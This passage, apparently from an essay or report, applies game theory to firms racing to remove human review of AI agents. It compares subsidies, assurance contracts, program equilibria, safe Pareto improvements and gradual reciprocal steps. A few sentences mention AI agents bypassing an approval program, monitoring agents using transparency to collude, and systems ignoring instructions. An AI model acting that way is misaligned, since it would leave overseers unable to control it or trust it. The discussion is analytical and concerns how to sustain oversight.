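Other changes could work in the opposite direction. If unreviewed errors pile up in a firm's systems and bringing back reviewers would limit the damage, P falls relative to S, and p* falls with it. Better tools for checking AI output could also make review easier to restore. Nobody seems to have measured these effects against the loss of skills. Even so, a firm can prevent some of the fall in S by having a small team review a sample of decisions to maintain its skills. This keeps restraint viable if the firm's rivals later become willing to stop.

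## Can a mechanism remove the racing equilibrium?

An expected fine above 2 on every racing firm removes the racing equilibrium in the standard example, so no firm has to guess what its rival will do. But a regulator may lack the power to impose such a fine, and nobody can fine two rival states. Economists and computer scientists have designed other ways to make restraint safe for a player that doesn't trust its rival. These designs depend on payoffs, so in principle they apply to both delegation and development. The designs differ in what has to be enforced and verified, and both tasks are usually harder for delegation.

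### Paying one firm more than the other

A government subsidy for keeping human review raises both R and S for the firm that receives it. It therefore has the same thresholds as a fine, at 1 against a restrained rival and 2 against a racing one.

| Subsidy to A | Subsidy to B | Total | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.2 | Both restrain, or both race |
| 2.1 | 2.1 | 4.2 | Both restrain |
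| 2.1 | 1.1 | 3.2 | Both restrain |

With the unequal subsidies in the last row, A gets 2.1 by restraining if B races and 6.1 if B restrains, compared with 2 and 5 from racing. A therefore restrains whatever B does. B would race if it expected A to race, but it can work out that A will restrain. In that case B gets 5.1 by restraining and 5 by racing, so B restrains too.

Economists call this method "divide and conquer". Segal (2003), in *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*, studied what happens when the party offering contracts cannot coordinate the recipients on the equilibrium it prefers. Winter (2003), in *Incentives and Discrimination*, showed that the best incentive scheme may have to reward identical people differently for doing the same thing. Halac (2024), in *Contracting for Coordination*, gives the general rule and an example with the same gaps of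 1 and 2 as the standard example. Under this rule, the party offering contracts puts the players in some order and pays each just enough to act if everyone earlier in the order acts and nobody later does. When each player's action makes the others more willing to act, no cheaper set of fixed payments guarantees that everyone acts.

The saving shrinks as the market grows. Suppose five firms face the standard payoffs and a single racing firm removes the benefit of restraint for everyone. The first four firms in the order then each need a subsidy of just over 2, and the last needs just over 1. The total is 9, compared with 10 for making restraint dominant for every firm. If a firm instead gets that benefit once two of its four rivals show restraint, only the first two firms need the larger subsidy, and the total falls to 7.

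When firms differ, the order matters. In Halac's example, two investors with 10 and 20 units of capital can each earn 10% elsewhere, and a project's chance of success is the share of 30 units that they invest. Investors receive a return only if the project succeeds. The larger investor, counting only on its own money, sees a 2/3 chance of success and needs a promised return of 15%. The smaller investor can then count on the larger one investing, so it needs only 10%, and the promised returns total 4 units. In the opposite order, the smaller investor needs 30% and the larger needs 10%, for a total of 5 units. The cheaper scheme therefore promises the larger investor a higher rate.

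*Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts* (Chan, 2025) finds that for a public good, the scheme should start with those who value the good least. If reliable software is a public good for the industry, the most generous subsidy would go to the firm that cares least about reliability. The other firms would probably object. Even if the firms were identical, one with a smaller subsidy could complain that the government was helping its competitor.

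Unequal treatment may be easier to defend in inspections. If the fine for dropping review is 10, a regulator that wants to rule out joint racing could inspect A slightly more than 20% of the time and B slightly more than 10%, instead of inspecting both more than 20% of the time. This would require a quarter fewer inspections, and neither firm would pay a fine if the scheme worked.

### Equal subsidies and private offers

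Divide and conquer requires B to trust A's reasoning, though it doesn't require B to be optimistic. With a subsidy of 1.1, B must be 90% sure that A will restrain itself. If A's managers misunderstand the scheme or have a hidden reason to race, B might race too. Raising B's subsidy to 1.5 would lower the required confidence to 50%.

*Unraveling Coordination Problems* (Heijmans, 2023) proposes equal subsidies that are too small to make the desired action dominant for anyone. It assumes that each firm observes the payoffs with a small private error, as in Carlsson and van Damme's global games, so the subsidies only have to make the desired action risk dominant. In the standard example, each firm would need just over 1.5, for a total of just over 3, the same total as with divide and conquer. But if the firms know the payoffs exactly, joint racing is still an equilibrium.

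In *Comparing Subsidies to Solve Coordination Failure*, Heijmans and Suetens tested both kinds of subsidy experimentally. Subsidies that made the better equilibrium risk dominant increased coordination more effectively, or at a lower cost, than divide and conquer. Removing the bad equilibrium in theory may therefore matter less than giving every player a reasonable margin. Under divide and conquer, the second player has almost no margin if the government pays only the minimum.

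The terms also have to be public, because B restrains only if it knows what A receives. *Private contracting with externalities* (Miklós-Thal and Shaffer, 2017) finds that divide-and-conquer offers cannot arise in equilibrium when offers are private and an unexpected offer doesn't change its recipient's beliefs about what the others were offered.

A government may have no power over one of the firms. Li (2025), in *Contracting against Non-contractible Outsider*, studies this case and finds that the government cannot rely on an outsider's response unless its scheme guarantees that response. In the standard example, paying the domestic firm more than 2 makes it restrain, but a foreign rival then races and gets 5 instead of 4. If the rival got only 3 from racing (T = 3), it would restrain too. A country can therefore lead its rivals out of the racing equilibrium by paying only its own firms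 in a stag hunt, but not in a prisoner's dilemma.

Payments that depend on what both firms do can be equal and cheap. Suppose the government pays each firm 1.1 if both restrain, and promises 2.1 to a firm that restrains alone. R is then 5.1 and S is 2.1, so restraint is dominant for both firms, and the government pays only 2.2 in total. Chan notes that such contracts make it easy to guarantee a single equilibrium, but that in many real settings only separate deals with each party are possible. *Costless Coordination through Public Contracting* (Yuan, 2026) avoids unequal pay in team projects by asking members to choose publicly between the messages "collaborate" and "monopolize", which determine their bonuses if the team succeeds.

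### A contract that binds only if everyone signs

Firms can also protect themselves without government money by making a contract conditional on both signing it. The contract could require both firms to keep human review. If either refuses to sign, neither has any obligation and both race as before.

| | Firm B signs | Firm B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A signs** | 4, 4 | 2, 2 |
| **Firm A refuses** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

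A firm that signs while its rival refuses can keep racing, so it gets 2, the same as if it had refused. Signing therefore carries no risk, and it is the better choice if there is any chance the rival will sign. Unlike a non-binding pledge, the contract requires a firm to restrain only once its rival has the same obligation.

Both firms refusing to sign is still an equilibrium, because neither can change the result by signing alone. This equilibrium is weak, but a small cost of signing can strengthen it. If each firm must pay lawyers 0.1 to review the contract before signing, then signing is worthwhile only if the firm thinks there is more than a 5% chance that its rival will sign.

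The economist Alexander Tabarrok removes this equilibrium in *The Private Provision of Public Goods via Dominant Assurance Contracts* (1998) with a contract that pays those who sign if too few others do. An insurer could promise 0.1 to a firm that signs alone and charge each firm 0.3 if both sign. A lone signer then gets 2.1 instead of 2, and each firm gets 3.7 if both sign. Signing is strictly dominant, so both firms sign and the insurer earns 0.6 without paying anyone. The insurer loses money only if one firm signs and the other refuses, so it has a reason to find out first whether either firm is a committed racer.

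### What breaks the contract

The payoff of 4 assumes that firms keep the contract after signing it. An expected penalty for breach works like a fine on every firm that races. If the penalty is below 1, both firms sign and race anyway. If it is between 1 and 2, signing turns the game into a stag hunt, and if both then race, they are worse off than with no contract.

Signing may then reveal what a firm intends. With a penalty of 1.5, signing and then racing beats the 2 from refusing only if the rival is more than 50% likely to restrain. At those odds, signing and restraining is better still, so a rational firm that signs must intend to restrain. With a penalty of 1.2, however, a rational firm might sign and still race. If it is 60% sure that its rival will restrain, it expects 2.6 from signing and racing, 2.4 from signing and restraining, and 2 from refusing.

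Hidden delegation weakens enforcement further. If an auditor catches only one breach in ten, the penalty has to be above 20. An honest firm could also get the worst payoff, S, without knowing why its rival releases features so much faster.

Requiring everyone to sign gives each firm a veto. If ten firms each independently have a 95% chance of signing, all ten sign about 60% of the time. A firm might also refuse in order to demand payment. In a market of five, the other four would each gain 2 from an agreement, so the fifth could ask for up to 8. Until every firm signs, the race continues and the firms' reviewers lose their skills.

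Requiring fewer signatures prevents one firm from blocking the contract but rewards firms that stay out. Suppose the contract takes effect once four of the five firms sign, and that a firm that restrains is better off than if everyone raced, provided at least three of its rivals also restrain. Each of the four signatories gets 4, while the outsider races and gets 5. Each firm is willing to sign if its signature is needed but would rather be the one left out, so the firms face a game like chicken over who has to sign.

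States face this problem in environmental treaties. Scott Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) finds that when no authority can compel countries to take part, a treaty tends to attract many members only if it adds little to what they would do anyway. A rule that the treaty takes effect only if every country joins may not be credible, because if one country refused, the others might still gain by going ahead without it.

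Barrett later studied an exception, the 1987 Montreal Protocol on substances that damage the ozone layer. It took effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of estimated consumption, had ratified it. It also restricted trade in those substances with countries that stayed out, which made joining more attractive as membership grew. A contract on human review could copy this trade restriction if its members included large customers that agreed to buy only from other members.

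Conditional offers can also reveal information about the players who make them. Celik and Peters find in *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design* that, because of this, contracts players offer one another can support outcomes that a central designer cannot achieve without the power to punish those who refuse to take part. With many parties, though, Segal (1999) finds in *Contracting with Externalities* that noise can undo the benefits of making each deal depend on what the others say.

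### Programs that read each other

Software can replace the contract if each firm lets a program decide whether its AI agents need human approval, and that program can read the rival's program first. A simple version restrains if the two programs are identical and races otherwise. If both firms use it, each gets 4. If one firm switches to a different program, its rival races, and the firm that switched gets at most 2.

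In a 2004 paper, Moshe Tennenholtz called a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither player gains by replacing its own. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the identical-copy program back to a 1984 paper by McAfee. When each firm chooses between this program and one that always races, the payoffs are the same as in the contract matrix. Two programs that always race also remain an equilibrium. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves that the same holds for any pure equilibrium of the original game.

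But the firms also have to choose programs that recognise each other. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy is enough to make the other defect against it. If each firm wrote its own version, the game would look like this:

| | Firm B uses version 1 | Firm B uses version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A uses version 1** | 4, 4 | 2, 2 |
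| **Firm A uses version 2** | 2, 2 | 4, 4 |

Both firms could want restraint and still race because their programs are formatted differently. They can solve this by agreeing on a standard program, which should be easy because neither version favours either firm.

A more flexible program looks for a mathematical proof, up to a set length, that its rival will restrain against it. It restrains if it finds one and races otherwise. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, the program never restrains against a racer. Duclaux and colleagues explain that earlier work by Andrew Critch and others showed that two copies of the program both restrain if the length limit is large enough, even though each needs a proof about the other that depends on the other's own search. The argument relies on a version of Löb's theorem. Roughly, if a system can prove that a statement is true if it has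 a proof, it can prove the statement itself. Here, a proof that both programs restrain would cause both to restrain.

This program can cooperate with programs written differently from itself. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that it can also cooperate with a program that usually simulates its rival and copies the result. Recognition is therefore less of a problem for well-designed programs than the example with comments suggests.

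The greater practical problem is access. A rule that decides which code changes need approval could be short enough to publish and check, but proving anything about a language model with billions of weights is much harder. Each firm would also need evidence that its rival was running the published program and that no AI agent could bypass it. Duclaux and colleagues study programs that have only partial information about each other. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more transparency increased the cooperation that equilibria could sustain. They warn that AI agents meant to check one another could use the same transparency to collude.

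### Changing the representatives' instructions

Principals may delegate a decision to representatives, human or AI, without knowing which equilibrium the representatives will reach. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) look for new instructions that leave every principal at least as well off as the original instructions would, whichever equilibrium those would have led to. They call such a change a safe Pareto improvement.

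In their example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand it. Both commissions will raise an army, because a country without one would be at the mercy of a country that has one. The payoffs are then those of chicken:

| | Country B demands | Country B refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **Country A demands** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Country A refrains** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

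If both make demands, they fight a war worth −3 to each. If neither country had an army, two demands would lead to a harmless outcome worth 1 to each, and the other three outcomes would be worth the same as before. So the countries tell their commissions not to raise an army, but to treat two demands as though they were still worth −3. The commissions face the same payoffs and should make the same choices. If they would have gone to war, each country now gets 1 instead of −3, and otherwise nothing changes.

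The countries don't need to know how likely war was. If both commissions followed the game's only symmetric equilibrium, each would make a demand a quarter of the time and war would break out one time in 16. The new instructions would then raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1.

The commissions have to treat a clash as bad even though it is now harmless. If they used its true value of 1, each would do better by making a demand, whatever the other did. Both would then make demands, and both countries would always get 1. A country that had expected to get 2 would therefore refuse the arrangement.

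Oesterheld and Conitzer's guarantee depends on these assumptions:

- Representatives never choose a strictly dominated action, and removing such actions doesn't change how they play.
- They play games with the same structure in the same way, even if the actions have different names.
- Each country's instruction is binding and applies only if the other country gives the matching one.

AI representatives may violate the assumption about names, as the small language model in Pham and colleagues' experiments did, so principals would have to test whether their systems treat the two games alike. The guarantee also fails if a system ignores its instructions, which Sourbut and colleagues would call a failure of control.

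Safe Pareto improvements do less to solve the race itself. In the standard example, representatives would certainly race, so a joint instruction to restrain is already a safe Pareto improvement. The same is true in a stag hunt, because no outcome is better for either firm than joint restraint. In both cases, the instruction amounts to the contract that binds only if everyone signs.

The method is most useful when the principals expect different things. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) points out that in chicken, each side may expect the other to give way, so no fixed compromise looks better to both. In the paper's example, each side loses 9 in a crash. By committing to side payments and a different set of actions, the players create a game with the same structure in which each loses only 2 in a crash and no outcome is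 worse for anyone.

Such an improvement doesn't always exist. Take the earlier race with T = 7 and a fine of 2.5, where a lone racer gets 4.5, a lone restrainer gets 0 and joint restraint gives each firm 4. No outcome gives the firms a higher total than joint restraint, so those payoffs must stay at 4 each. To preserve the structure of the game, the new payoffs must keep their distances from 4 in proportion. Shrinking those distances would reduce the lone racer's 4.5, and stretching them would reduce the lone restrainer's 0, so the firms would need outside money to improve on the game. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest selling an outside party a financial contract tied to the game's outcome, which makes an improvement possible in almost any game whose total payoff can vary.

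Other versions change what the principals need to see or who makes the change. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) uses commitments, such as disarmament, whose breach others can detect by observing what the players do. This would suit firms that won't show each other their AI systems' instructions. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), programs compute the outcome of their default choices and switch to a better one if those choices clash. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) applies the idea to someone choosing a game for others, so a regulator could use it to compare rules without predicting which equilibrium each would produce.

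### One module at a time

If nobody can enforce a contract or read the rival's code, firms can still reduce what they risk at each step. Suppose each accounting firm's software has ten modules, and each module accounts for a tenth of the payoffs in the standard example. Both firms are racing on all ten. Each agrees to restore human review on one more module every quarter, as long as the other does the same. If either cheats, both go back to racing.

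A firm whose rival cheats in the first quarter loses 0.2, instead of the 2 it would lose by restoring all its reviewers at once. With a discount factor of δ, following the plan together is worth

0.2(1 − δ¹⁰)/(1 − δ)²

more than racing forever. A firm that races from the start against a rival following the plan gains 0.3 once. The table compares the plan with restoring all review at once under the trigger strategy.

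| Discount factor | Confidence needed, all at once | Confidence needed, ten steps | Gain over joint racing, all at once | Gain over joint racing, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 86% | 44% | 3.3 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 50% | 18% | 5.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 11% | 2% | 20.0 | 13.0 |

Small steps make trust much less risky, but they keep firms racing on most of their modules for longer. Patient firms lose about a third of the gain as a result, while impatient firms lose most of it. Joint racing remains an equilibrium because no firm benefits from taking a step that its rival won't match.

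The required confidence shown in the table assumes that a cheat races from the beginning. A rival could instead cooperate for nine quarters and cheat when all ten modules are at stake. At that point, both firms want to keep cooperating only if the discount factor is at least 1/3, the same threshold as for full restraint. Like the trigger strategy, the plan fails if the firms know which quarter will be the last.

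Laboratory evidence supports gradual steps when players need one another's contributions. *One Step at a Time* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) compared groups that started with high stakes, groups that jumped from low to high stakes, and groups whose stakes rose slowly. The groups with slowly rising stakes coordinated best once the stakes were high. States have also taken reciprocal steps without first signing a treaty. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced large cuts in US tactical nuclear weapons, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar Soviet cuts eight days later.

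Delegation is easier to divide into steps than the final stage of a development race, in which one advance might decide the winner. But each step has to be worth something on its own. Restoring review of one essential module could cost a firm far more than a tenth of its business if customers leave because that module is slower to improve. The firms would do better to start with a module that matters little to customers and then move on to ones that matter more, so that they learn something about each other's intentions.

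### What each design needs

| Design | Is joint racing still an equilibrium? | Enforcement needed | Verification needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidy above 2 for each firm that restrains | No | A government that pays as promised | Whether each firm has kept human review |
| Divide and conquer, with subsidies above 2 and above 1 | No | The same, on public terms | The same |
| Contract that binds only if all sign | Yes, but signing carries no risk | An expected penalty above 2 for breach | Whether each signatory has kept human review |
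| Dominant assurance contract | No | The same penalty, and payment to signers if the contract fails | The same, and who signed |
| Programs that read each other | Yes, but using a conditional program carries no risk | No way to replace or bypass the program | The rival's code, and proof that it is the code in use |
| Safe Pareto improvement | Depends on the game; the change may only make a clash less harmful | Binding instructions that apply only if they match | The rival's instructions, or a breach that is visible afterwards |
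| Small reciprocal steps | Yes, but each early step risks little | None beyond each side's ability to stop | Each step, before the next one begins |
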